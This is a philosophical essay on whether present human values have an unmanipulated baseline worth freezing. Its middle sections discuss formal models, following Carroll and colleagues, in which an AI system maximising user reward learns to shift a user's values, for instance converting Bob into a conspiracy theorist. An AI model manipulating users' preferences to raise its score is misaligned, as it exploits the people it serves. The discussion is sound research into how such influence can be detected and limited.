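Some realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are flawed and that it is less implausible than most people have assumed. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares ethics with mathematics. If there are moral truths and people sometimes recognise them, then an explanation of moral beliefs that mentions only biological and social causes is incomplete, just as it would be for competent mathematical beliefs. Street's defenders can answer that it is easier to see why true beliefs are useful in mathematics than in ethics. Someone who sees four lions enter a cave and three come out is safer knowing that one is still inside.

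Other critics doubt the evolutionary history itself. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. Kahane objects that it is unclear what Street means by calling our values "saturated" with evolutionary influence. If she means all of them, the claim is hard to reconcile with how much values differ between and within cultures. If she means many of them, perhaps we should only lose some confidence in the ones that evolution has influenced most.

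Doubting that evolution shaped our values may not help the realist much, though. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, reports that several philosophers consider the evolutionary part of the argument largely irrelevant, because another cause equally insensitive to moral truth would raise the same problem. Suppose that medieval marriage rules, rather than natural selection, led Europeans to value independence. The realist would still have to explain why bishops worried about incest happened to lead Europe towards the moral truth. Hopster gives the evidence more weight than these philosophers do, but still thinks that realists who deny the evolutionary premise can face an empirical challenge.

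A different reply is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a philosophy course handout, describes this reply as common. Evolution also shaped our judgements about what we have reason to believe. If the argument shows that reasons for action depend on our attitudes, it seems to show the same about reasons for belief, and many people who could accept the first conclusion find the second crazy. It is hard to believe that fossils are evidence of extinct animals only because of our attitudes.

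Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the realist has a tenable position whether a given claim about value is true or false. For example, if pain is usually bad, then creatures that evolved to hate it got it right. If pain is not usually bad, then evolution misled us about it, and the realist can accept that. Skarsaune concludes that either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge.

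This argument may seem circular, because we can't tell which case we are in without relying on the evolved judgement that pain is bad. But we also have to rely on our senses to check our senses, and few people doubt that physical objects exist for that reason.

Street has a separate argument about pain. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If that sensation still counts as pain, it is hard to see why they have a reason to get rid of it. If it doesn't, then pain has to be something the sufferer dislikes, so its badness depends on an attitude. A realist can reply that a raw dislike is not a judgement, and that only our judgements need to match independent truths. Nobody has settled this dispute, but a realist clearly has more to say than Street's dilemma suggests.

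### Why the anti-realist escapes

The anti-realist doesn't need any of these replies. If what matters depends on the attitudes of those who value things, then there was never an independent truth about value for evolution to steer us away from. Kahane argues that these debunking arguments presuppose objectivism, roughly what this report calls realism, and that people who use them often overlook this. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, for example, use evolutionary explanations to attack the intuition that it is wrong to push one man in front of a trolley to save five. Kahane points out that an opponent who rejects objectivism, as the philosopher Bernard Williams did, has no reason to be persuaded.

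Dale and Saad compare morality, on such views, to etiquette. Nobody tries to debunk the rule against talking with your mouth full by showing that its history is accidental. People's attitudes determine what is polite, so if they had developed different attitudes, different things would have been polite.

Anti-realists can still say that people make moral mistakes. Street gives the example of a man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment. On one anti-realist view, he is mistaken by his own standards if he would drop this judgement after bringing all his judgements into line with one another and with the facts, a state called reflective equilibrium. Street's fuller theory of value builds on this idea, but anti-realists need only the claim that value depends on attitudes to escape the dilemma.

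This weakens one version of the no-pristine-baseline objection. Telling people that their values just happened to come from evolution, schools and advertisers works like Joyce's pill only if there is an independent truth that those influences might have missed. Anti-realists, who have the most obvious motive for freezing present values, deny that there is one. The objector can still say that it is arbitrary to favour present values over others with equally accidental origins. This complaint concerns the choice between sets of values and doesn't show that anything is wrong with the present ones.

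### How debunking can come back

Dale and Saad doubt that anti-realism fully escapes the debunking arguments. They note that the claim "what matters depends on our attitudes" is naturally read as true whatever our attitudes are. If evolution could have misled people about independent moral truths, perhaps it misled them about this claim too. However, it is hard to see which pressure on our ancestors would have done so, and a worry this general would threaten much other philosophy. They also point out that some anti-realists want to keep objective-sounding statements, such as that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. The better a theory accounts for such statements, the more its defenders have to explain why the debunking arguments don't apply to it too.

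Their example about food waste is more troublesome. It uses a simple anti-realist theory on which the true moral claims are those that would survive a certain process of reflection, one that starts from people's actual moral attitudes and takes in all the facts. A woman believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose the facts include something about human evolution that would lead her to give up this belief by the end of that process. On this theory, her belief is then false, so evidence for the evolutionary facts is evidence against the belief.

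Dale and Saad don't say what the facts are, so suppose that disgust at waste evolved among people who were often hungry, and that modern people feel it just as strongly about a stale crust that nobody could have eaten. The woman also cares whether her moral rules protect anyone. When she learns why the crust bothers her, she stops believing that wasting food is always wrong, but she still believes it is wrong to throw away food that others need. Another woman might learn the same facts and still refuse to waste a crumb, out of respect for her grandparents, who survived a famine. If that attitude survived full reflection, the evolutionary facts would not be evidence against her belief.

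The result is in one way stronger than Joyce's. Learning about the pill leaves open whether baobabs are native to Australia, and you can look it up. If the first woman would give up her belief on full reflection, there is nothing further to look up, because on this theory that is what makes it false. But the evolutionary facts have this effect only because of her other attitudes. They matter because she cares about them, as she might care about a discovery about landfill or world hunger. Dale and Saad also stipulate that reflection would eliminate the belief. They show that an origin can discredit a value on an anti-realist view, but not how often this happens.

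### When people learn whose interest a value served

Commercial persuasion is a more familiar case. *Manufacturing Preferences* (2026), a blog post, describes the market for skin-lightening products in India, which brings in billions of dollars a year. The post attributes a preference for lighter skin to decades of advertising that associates it with success and social mobility, as well as to colonial history and the film industry.

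Imagine a woman in Delhi who has always thought lighter skin more beautiful, and who is slightly disappointed when her daughter is born dark. Then she reads that companies selling skin-lightening creams have encouraged this feeling. The feeling may fade, because she doesn't want a cosmetics firm to decide how she sees her own child, and she no longer trusts a feeling that such firms helped shape.

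If she had believed only that lighter skin would help her daughter find a job or a husband, learning that advertisements had shaped her preference would not show she was wrong, since employers and suitors have seen the same advertisements. If she stopped buying the creams because many contain harmful ingredients, that would be a reason regardless of where her preference came from. The origin matters to her sense that lighter skin is better in itself.

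Losing a value also doesn't prove that anything was wrong with it. Kahane quotes Nietzsche's remark that belief in God "falls away" once people understand how it arose. But people can lose a value through boredom or embarrassment, and they can keep one they have every reason to reject. The woman in Delhi might keep feeling disappointed for years while wishing she didn't. Her disapproval of the preference, and of how she acquired it, discredits it when she knows the facts. A reader who learns that publishers and schoolteachers, some of them paid to do so, gave her a taste for Austen will probably be grateful to them.

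Someone who disapproved of every value she didn't choose would have to discard everything she cares about, including whatever made that rule attractive. To choose her first values, she would have needed some earlier value to choose by, and she didn't choose that one. For an anti-realist, then, an unchosen origin is not in itself a defect. A particular origin can still discredit a particular value if its holder has other standards that condemn that origin.

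The objector therefore can't dismiss all present values at once by pointing to their history. They have to argue against each value separately, and partly person by person, because two people can react differently to the same discovery about a value's origin.

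## Is there any unmanipulated state that could serve as a baseline?

If a particular history can discredit a particular value, a supporter of a freeze might try to remove the effects of that history and protect the values that remain. This requires some idea of what people would value without it. The recent past is unlikely to help, since even Germans born after 1975 seem to have absorbed some of what Nazi schools taught. Philosophers have looked instead to human beings before society existed and to people freed by a better society. Computer scientists have tried a more modest comparison, between a person and the same person without one influence.

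### Human nature before society

Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1755), in the *Discourse on Inequality*, describes human beings who live alone in the forest, have no language, and want little besides food, sex and sleep. By comparison, the vanity and greed of eighteenth-century Paris look like products of society rather than nature. Rousseau thinks earlier philosophers all felt the need to go back to a state of nature but failed to reach it, because they gave natural man the pride and avarice they had observed in the people around them.

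Rousseau admits that the natural state "perhaps never did exist, and probably never will exist". He adds that, according to the Bible, the first man took instruction directly from God and so never lived in it. He still thinks we need a true idea of this state to judge our present one, but nobody can check whether an idea of it is true. Rousseau's natural man depends on nobody and pities suffering creatures, and a sceptic could say that Rousseau gave him these traits because he found them lacking in Paris.

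Suppose Rousseau was right and such people once existed. Nobody would have manipulated them, but they would still not be a pristine baseline, because natural selection gave them their appetites and nobody endorsed that. There also seems to be little reason to protect their values, which are hardly more numerous than the innate wants on Hayek's list and don't include friendship, justice or music. A supporter of a freeze could include friendship on the ground that society was right to add it, but would then be using that judgement, rather than the natural state, to decide which values deserve protection.

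A century later, John Stuart Mill (1869), in *The Subjection of Women*, attacked a more specific appeal to nature, the claim that men's power over women was justified because women were naturally submissive. Mill replied that what people called the nature of women was "an eminently artificial thing", the result of repression in some directions and unnatural stimulation in others. He argued that men had wanted willing servants rather than forced ones, so they had girls taught from their earliest years that a good woman gives way to others. He compared the result to a plant grown partly in a hothouse and partly in the snow, whose owner believes it grew that way by itself.

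In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill argues that nobody can know women's true nature until society gives them freedom. He therefore proposes removing the restrictions on women and seeing what they do, rather than trying to reconstruct what they were like before those restrictions existed. We can learn a great deal from this experiment, and much of what men used to call impossible for women has turned out to be easy. But it shows what women value in a freer society, where parents, schools and employers still influence them. Mill would remove only one set of influences, which he chose because he thought it unjust.

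This doesn't weaken his case against subjection, because he never needed to know what women's nature was. If nobody knows it, nobody can use it to justify keeping women out of the professions. But someone who wants to freeze values because they are natural or original does need to know which values those are.

### Marcuse and the liberated self

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse looked for the real self in the future. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he distinguishes true needs from false ones. Powerful interests impose false needs on people to keep them in their place, and these needs perpetuate toil, aggression, misery and injustice. He thinks most of the familiar needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest are false. Galbraith had allowed that a want might deserve satisfaction whatever its origin, but Marcuse is less forgiving. He warns that people may delight in satisfying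 a false need, so their enjoyment does not show that the need is really theirs.

If enjoyment doesn't show whether a need is false, somebody has to decide. Marcuse says that in the end individuals must answer for themselves, and that no tribunal may justly do it for them. But he thinks their answers count only when they are free to give them, and that people whom society has indoctrinated down to their instincts are not free. People would therefore have to be liberated before they could say which needs were false, but they couldn't want to be liberated until they recognised some needs as false.

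A man works overtime to buy a new car every three years and says he loves cars. Marcuse can't accept his word as proof that he does. If the man then spent a year on a commune and stopped caring about cars, Marcuse might call him liberated, while his car dealer might say the commune had brainwashed him. They agree about what happened, so to decide between them we need a view about which life is better, or about which of the two influences on him was fairer.

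Marcuse has such a view. He thinks the needs for food, clothing and housing have an unqualified claim to be met, and he judges other needs by whether satisfying them helps everyone to develop with as little toil and misery as possible. That may be a good standard, but anyone who accepts it can apply it to the man's love of cars without first finding out what his liberated self would say. One could also ask what the man would want with better information and more time to think, but this protects a way of improving values rather than a state anyone has ever been in.

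### The socially formed self

Rousseau and Marcuse both suppose that there is a self that society distorts. Feminist philosophers rejected this idea in the relational theories of autonomy they developed from the 1980s on. Autonomy means governing oneself, and on an older view people do this best when others leave them alone. Annette Baier argued that human beings become persons only through long dependence on other persons, who teach them how to be persons. Jennifer Nedelsky argued that relationships with parents, teachers and friends, rather than isolation, enable people to be autonomous.

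Suppose a woman leaves a strict religious community at twenty, partly because an aunt taught her to argue. Without the community she would have had different values, and without the aunt she might have stayed. If we remove the influence of the community, the aunt, her parents and everyone else who ever spoke to her, we are left with an infant who can't talk, not with the woman's real values. Rousseau thought it very hard to find out what people would be like without society. On the relational view, there is no fact about what this woman would value without any influence, because she would not be anyone in particular.

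Some relational theorists claim only that people need others in order to develop the capacity to govern themselves. Others claim that autonomy partly consists in having the right kind of relationships, so that a wife whose husband controls all her money and movements lacks it even if she is content. Neither group thinks all influence is equally good. Both can say that the aunt made her niece better able to question what people told her, and that the community tried to prevent this. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems change what people want, draws on related feminist and critical race scholarship, which argues that unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience, so nobody should take those preferences at face value.

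The relational theorist therefore agrees with the objector that no pre-social baseline exists, but still distinguishes better from worse ways of forming a person. That distinction relies on valuing the ability to question and direct one's own life.

### Influence as a departure from doing nothing

If the worry is about one AI system, it may be enough to know how someone's values would have developed without that system, even if other things would still have influenced them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses this idea mathematically.

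They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the result. The standard model has one reward function, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

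- *S* is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- Θ (theta) is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A single cognitive state is θ.
- *A* is the set of actions the AI system can take.
- *T* gives the probability of each next world state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
- R_θ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ. It scores what the system does by that person's lights.

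The cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how a person scores events, so a change in θ may be a change in belief or mood rather than in what the person cares about for its own sake.

A policy, π, is a rule by which the system chooses its actions, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. If θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the person's cognitive states at successive steps, then the "natural reward evolution" is the probability of each possible sequence of them when the system does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes these probabilities:

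P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

Here P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that the system follows". By this definition, a system can influence someone without intending to, and it can influence them for the better.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who has two possible cognitive states, "natural" and "influenced". At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Each exposure scores −100 by Bob's original values and +100 by his values as a conspiracy theorist. In a version they describe as mathematically identical, doing nothing scores +10 by the original values and −100 by the new ones.

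Suppose the system tries to maximise Bob's total score, using whatever values he has at each step. Bob starts in his natural state, and the totals are as follows.

| Number of steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +10 |
| 2 | 0 | +20 |
| 3 | +100 | +30 |

Over three or more steps, converting him gives the higher score. This would still be true if doing nothing scored 0 by his original values, although the two policies would then tie at two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period have roughly this objective, because a click reflects what the user wants when they click.

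One remedy is to score everything by the values Bob had at the start, but this locks in whatever those values happen to be. If he starts as natural Bob, constant exposure scores −300 over three steps and doing nothing scores +30, so the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives, constant exposure scores +300 and doing nothing scores −300, so the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist. If he recovered his original outlook, the system would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", adapting the term from the literature on value lock-in. Asking Bob from time to time whether he has changed his mind might not help, because a converted Bob may ask for more of the same.

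Bob's case shows, on a small scale, the problem with freezing values. A system that serves his initial values protects him from conspiracy theorists only if it starts doing so before they influence him.

Serving someone's initial values doesn't always preserve them, either. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after the ambition has gone, even though he then scores every step at −10.

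One could instead score each step by the values the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. Left alone, a converted Bob returns to his natural state after one step, so a system that plans several steps ahead would show him one more conspiracy theory and then stop. But if it makes a new plan at every step, each plan starts from the converted Bob, so the system shows him one more every time and never stops. The system would still push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition if it had done nothing.

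### The same numbers, with exercise

Most people who read about Bob will think that his natural values should count and his influenced ones should not. Carroll and colleagues then give a different example with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She scores a nudge at −100 when she is tired and +100 when she is energised. When energised, she also wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is too tired to want it.

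In Diana's case, many people will side with the values the system produced. Others will think she is entitled to her evening on the couch, and Carroll and colleagues admit that nudging her could be paternalistic. But if we think Bob's original values and Diana's new ones should prevail, no rule based only on the structure of the model can give both answers. We must be relying on other beliefs about the two cases, such as that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is good for people.

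One could object that the model is too sparse because it doesn't record which beliefs are false or whether Diana had asked for help. Carroll and colleagues grant that the result depends partly on what the model omits, but doubt that anyone could in practice put every relevant consideration into the scores. Even if someone could, the richer model would settle the two cases only because it included our reasons for judging them differently, and not because the system had caused a change.

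### What "doing nothing" leaves in place

Diana's case also shows how little the do-nothing baseline removes. Without the trainer, she is looking at her phone, where other companies' software selects what she sees. Bob, left to himself, still has friends, a television and whatever his school taught him. His "natural" development is how he would develop without this one system, in a world full of advertising and culture. Carroll and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They use the baseline because saying that a system influenced someone requires a point of comparison, and they note that the natural evolution of someone's values need not be perfect.

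It isn't always clear what would count as doing nothing. Researchers who study how social media platforms amplify certain posts have compared a platform's recommendations with a feed that shows the newest posts first, with random recommendations, with other recommender systems, and with no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues report that these researchers disagree about which comparison is most appropriate. Even a newest-first feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often, who may well be an advertiser.

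Research on side effects, which tries to stop AI agents from changing their surroundings unnecessarily, faces a similar choice of baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares three options. The first is the agent's starting state, but using it may penalize the agent for changes it did not cause. The second is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The third, which the paper adopts, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for one effect.

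All three baselines have counterparts for values. If we use a girl's values at ten as the baseline, growing up counts as damage. If we ask how she would have turned out without the system, we have to guess at a life that never happened, and the guess gets worse every year. If we compare each of the system's actions only with doing nothing from then on, any lasting change it has already made becomes part of the baseline.

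Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule that avoids choosing between a person's possible selves. The system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. This works for their example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In Bob's case, only inaction passes the test. Any possible self can veto a change, but not inaction. If a government has taught people to despise a minority, the system must leave their contempt alone if even one of their possible selves would object to losing it.

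### Choosing a baseline in 2026

Kanwal and Tran build on this model and make the choice of baseline more explicit. They propose limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences, measured as the distance between the preferences expected under the system's policy, π, and those expected under a baseline policy, π₀. This distance must stay below a set maximum at every step, and its sum over all steps must not exceed a fixed limit.

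Suppose an AI tutor makes a pupil love mathematics. If the baseline π₀ is no tuition at all, the distance may be large and the tutor may exceed the limit. If π₀ is a good human teacher who would have had the same effect, the distance is close to zero. Kanwal and Tran say that the appropriate baseline depends on cultural and developmental context. They mention a human tutor as a possible standard in education but leave the general choice open. They also argue that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, because respecting someone's agency may then require intervention.

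*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant estimates its user's values from the user's past and pulls the user towards that estimate. Experience pulls the user towards the values that best suit current conditions. For example, a user's value might be 0.5 on some scale, with the assistant's estimate at 0.3 and the best-suited value at 0.9. If the assistant closes a fifth of the gap between the user's value and its estimate at each step, it pulls the user back by 0.04. If experience closes a tenth of the gap between the user's value and the best-suited value, it pulls the user forward by 0.04. The two pulls then cancel out, and for the moment the user's value doesn't change.

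Tomašev and colleagues conclude that strong alignment to a user's past values can lock people into values that no longer suit their circumstances. This is a real argument against freezing present values, but it doesn't rely on a baseline free of influence. Their model gives each environment an "optimal" set of values, and people do worse the further their values are from it. Tomašev and colleagues treat these optimal values as adaptations to a society's current problems and say they are not making prescriptive ethical claims. A supporter of a freeze could therefore accept the model and still prefer to keep a value that had become inconvenient, as pacifists often do in wartime.

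### Measuring influence without a pristine baseline

Even without an unmanipulated baseline, researchers can test whether an AI system changes what people say they value. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who talked with an AI system for no more than ten minutes gave more priority to personal concerns than people who had no such conversation. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the scale, or about a third to a half of a standard deviation. Families, schools and advertisers had presumably influenced everyone in the study already, but the two groups could still be compared. It is less clear that anyone's values changed, because the conversation may only have brought certain priorities to mind. The experiment also could not separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time and reflection.

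A chemist can likewise test a river above and below a factory without a sample of water untouched by human activity. But the chemist also knows which substances are poisonous, and there is no comparable agreement about values. More concern for oneself might be selfish in one person but long overdue in someone who has spent years looking after everyone else. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a similar distinction about AI agents, noting that researchers who study side effects typically use a no-action baseline to measure an agent's impact rather than to judge its performance. We can use Carroll and colleagues' definition to show that a system influenced Bob, but not to judge whether he is worse off.

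The objector is right that no pristine baseline is available, at least if an influence counts as unendorsed whenever the person wasn't consulted about it. The claim is less certain if an influence counts as unendorsed only when the person would object to it on seeing it clearly, since many people know how their parents brought them up and approve of it.

Without an unmanipulated state to serve as a baseline, supporters of a freeze can't present today's values as a neutral starting point from which every departure is a distortion. But to call their choice arbitrary, the objector also needs the premise that only an unmanipulated state has a special claim to protection. The lack of such a state doesn't establish that premise or show that AI influence is harmless.

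Asking how someone's values changed may be more useful than asking what they were originally. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system learning from people whose moral preferences shift over time should ideally follow legitimate changes and may ignore illegitimate ones, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused the change. For example, if a woman changes her answer after thinking over all the information in front of her, the system should follow her, but perhaps not if she changes it because she has stopped reading half of the information. We can tell these cases apart without knowing what she would have thought in a state of nature.

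## If every value was caused, what separates manipulation from other influence?

Someone who accepts that there is no unmanipulated baseline may conclude that persuasive AI would be just one more cause of our values. Anyone who singles it out as a manipulator then has to explain how its influence differs from that of parents, priests and schoolteachers.

### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

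Philosophers of free will have argued for decades about a similar claim. Derk Pereboom describes a man called Professor Plum, who murders Ms White for selfish reasons. Nobody is threatening Plum, he approves of the desires he acts on, and he can grasp moral reasons and control himself in the light of them. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out Pereboom's four versions of the story:

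1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill White. Otherwise he would not have done so.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't intervene afterwards.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason in this way.
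4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future.

Plum doesn't seem responsible for the murder in the first case. Pereboom claims that no difference between any case and the next could explain why Plum is responsible in one but not the other. So Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and if our world is deterministic, neither is anyone else. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determined his decision in all four cases.

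We could construct a similar series for values, running from brain surgery through indoctrination to an ordinary childhood. Our conclusion would depend on where we start. If we start with the surgery and find no relevant difference between neighbouring cases, we should conclude that ordinary values are as suspect as implanted ones. To conclude that AI persuasion is harmless, we have to start with an ordinary childhood, which we accept, and work back until we accept the surgery too. The claim that neighbouring cases don't differ supports both arguments equally well.

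De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, divide replies to such arguments into soft-line and hard-line ones. A soft-line reply looks for a relevant difference between the manipulated person and the rest of us. Buckareff finds one in the first case, where Plum's decision depends on what the neuroscientists intend, and they can ensure that he decides as they intend. He compares this with an older example in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and then produces the nerve impulses that carry them out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist. On Buckareff's account, Plum decides intentionally in the fourth case but not in the first.

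The usual worry about soft-line replies is that a critic can invent another case that lacks the difference the reply relies on. In one such case, a goddess called Diana creates a fertilised egg, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will do a particular thing thirty years later. She never interferes with Ernie's reasoning, because she has finished her work before he is born. In another, a freak electromagnetic storm turns a gentle woman into a killer overnight, with no manipulator involved.

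A hard-line reply rejects the claim that the manipulated person isn't responsible. Michael McKenna starts with ordinary Plum and argues that an open-minded person, having no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, should stay undecided. If neighbouring cases really don't differ, that person should also stay undecided about the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists altered. Defenders of this reply often point to new parents and religious converts, who sometimes change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, Harry Frankfurt goes further and holds that even if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, that person would be responsible for acting on it.

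Frankfurt is talking about who deserves blame for what the person does next, so his view is less reassuring about AI than it may sound. De Marco and Cyr discuss a case of Alfred Mele's in which Sally goes to bed one of the gentlest people on earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants those of a murderer called Chuck. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him. Even if Frankfurt is right and Sally is to blame for George's death, the psychologists did something dreadful to her. McKenna, too, allows that people who escape such treatment can be responsible for the character they act from, while its victims are not.

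Causation also probably isn't what troubles people about these cases. In another variant, psychologists treat a woman called Paru much as they treated Sally, but chance settles only at the last moment whether she kills one neighbour, kills his twin or passes out. Many people will still judge that she isn't responsible for the murder, although nothing determined that she would commit it. Pereboom could reply that indeterminism doesn't give her enough control either. But if people object to what the psychologists did to Paru, pointing out that every value was caused doesn't answer their objection.

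### Teaching birds to fly

C. S. Lewis thought that teaching differs from manipulation, but that only moral realists could explain the difference. Carlsmith discusses Lewis's example of a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country in *On the abolition of man*. If the father believes this is objectively true, Lewis compares him to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. If he merely finds it useful for young men to believe it, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes his birds "for purposes of which the birds know nothing". Lewis feared that a future generation would gain the power to decide what all later generations value, and would no longer believe in any moral law that applied to both itself and them.

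Carlsmith, whose best guess is that anti-realism is true, rejects much of this but thinks Lewis found a serious difficulty. A realist can say that moral argument helps people see the truth and conditioning does not. An anti-realist can't say this about what people ultimately care about, though she can help others see what follows from the values they already have. If an agent cares only about making paperclips, for example, she can show it a better way to make them. But if she wants it to care about happiness instead, it isn't obvious how persuading it would differ from altering it to suit herself.

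She might resolve to influence others only in ways they would endorse. This rule is reasonable for adults but gives little guidance about young children. Carlsmith imagines a parent who wants to teach a child to share, but wonders whether the child is secretly a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, and would despise sharing on reflection. The question probably has no answer, because the child doesn't have settled values yet. Teaching nothing wouldn't avoid the problem, since neglect shapes children too. Carlsmith thinks adults also remain partly unformed, and that friendship, art and falling in love can change what they ultimately care about.

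His main reply to Lewis is that creating someone with certain values differs from overwriting the values of someone who already exists. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who will love only paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. You chose which values would exist, but you didn't override anyone's. Breaking into Alice's house at night and rewiring her brain would be different, because she already exists and doesn't want you to. Your intending Bob to love joy doesn't make him a slave either. He makes decisions with his own mind, as everyone does, and everyone's mind has a history.

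This distinction doesn't require a pristine baseline. Even if Alice loves paperclips because of an advertising campaign, rewiring her would still go against what she wants now. The distinction also explains why people object to what happened to Sally but not to evolution making humans fond of their children, since evolution didn't replace values those humans already had.

It doesn't settle every case, though. A dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself would overwrite nobody, and Carlsmith still counts this as a possible form of tyranny. Overwriting can also be justified. If the only way to stop a Nazi from shooting five children were a dart that permanently made him kind, Carlsmith thinks you could fire it, since it would have been permissible to shoot him. You couldn't fire it at a neighbour peacefully stacking paperclips in her garden, because she isn't about to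 kill anyone.

In most attempts to influence adults, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether people agreed to an encounter that might change them, understood what they were getting into and were free to leave. He also thinks it matters how the influence works. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons directly, though both would physically change his brain. He doubts that moral realism makes much difference here, since a Christian who is certain of the truth can still oppose the Inquisition.

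### Three jazz lovers, a revolutionary and a schoolroom

Several philosophers have proposed tests for acceptable influence that don't ask what someone's values would have been without it. Nora Ammann looks at how people come to hold a new value, whatever the value is. In one example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and eventually loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, but only Elsa's case seems objectionable.

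Ammann suggests that the difference depends on how far people direct the process themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, whereas the cult exploited weaknesses in Elsa's psychology so that she couldn't stop. Finley's case falls in between. A recommendation system keeps showing Finley videos about jazz, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and the company may have designed the system to hold people's attention.

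Ammann presents this test as a starting point and has not yet worked through parenting and education, where it has an obvious problem because a toddler can't redirect her upbringing. The test can also rule out changes that people would be glad of. Some worthwhile changes may be dangerous to stop halfway. And if pressing a button would make everyone in the world peaceful, the test would rule out pressing it unless everyone affected could somehow steer or refuse the change. Ammann accepts this because giving up the requirement could lead to something much worse.

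John Christman starts with a value a person already holds and considers her attitude to how it formed. In an early version, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), the test is whether she resisted the development of a desire, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, the test is whether she would disown the value if she knew how she had acquired it. Christman's example is a woman devoted to revolutionary politics only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she no longer remembers. If learning this would make her reject her devotion as alien, she is not autonomous with respect to it.

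The two versions can give different answers. Imagine a girl whose parents made her practise the piano every evening. At nine she would have stopped them if she could, but at thirty she loves playing. She fails the early version but passes the later one, which seems the better result. Christman similarly argues that someone can regret a strict upbringing while accepting the person it produced. According to a review of his later book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in his view people can be autonomous even if they could never give up their deepest commitments, as long as sustained reflection would not alienate them from those commitments.

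A skilled manipulator could make people approve of the manipulation. In the model by Carroll and colleagues, for example, Bob approves of more conspiracy theories once he has been converted. Christman therefore requires that nothing distort the reflection itself. He excludes reflection under drugs or intimidation, and reflection by people whose education left them hardly able to question anything. This requirement doesn't depend on a pristine set of values, but it relies on a view of what good reflection is, and people learn that view from somewhere too.

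Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of someone's power doesn't justify that power if the power itself produced their acceptance. The ruling class in some country might, for example, have taught the poor to accept its hierarchy as just. Prinz and Rossi (2017), in *Political realism as ideology critique*, note that Williams himself saw the main difficulty, deciding when coercive power has "produced" a belief in the relevant sense. All schooling involves some power over pupils, and Williams thought that much good teaching was a kind of benign seduction.

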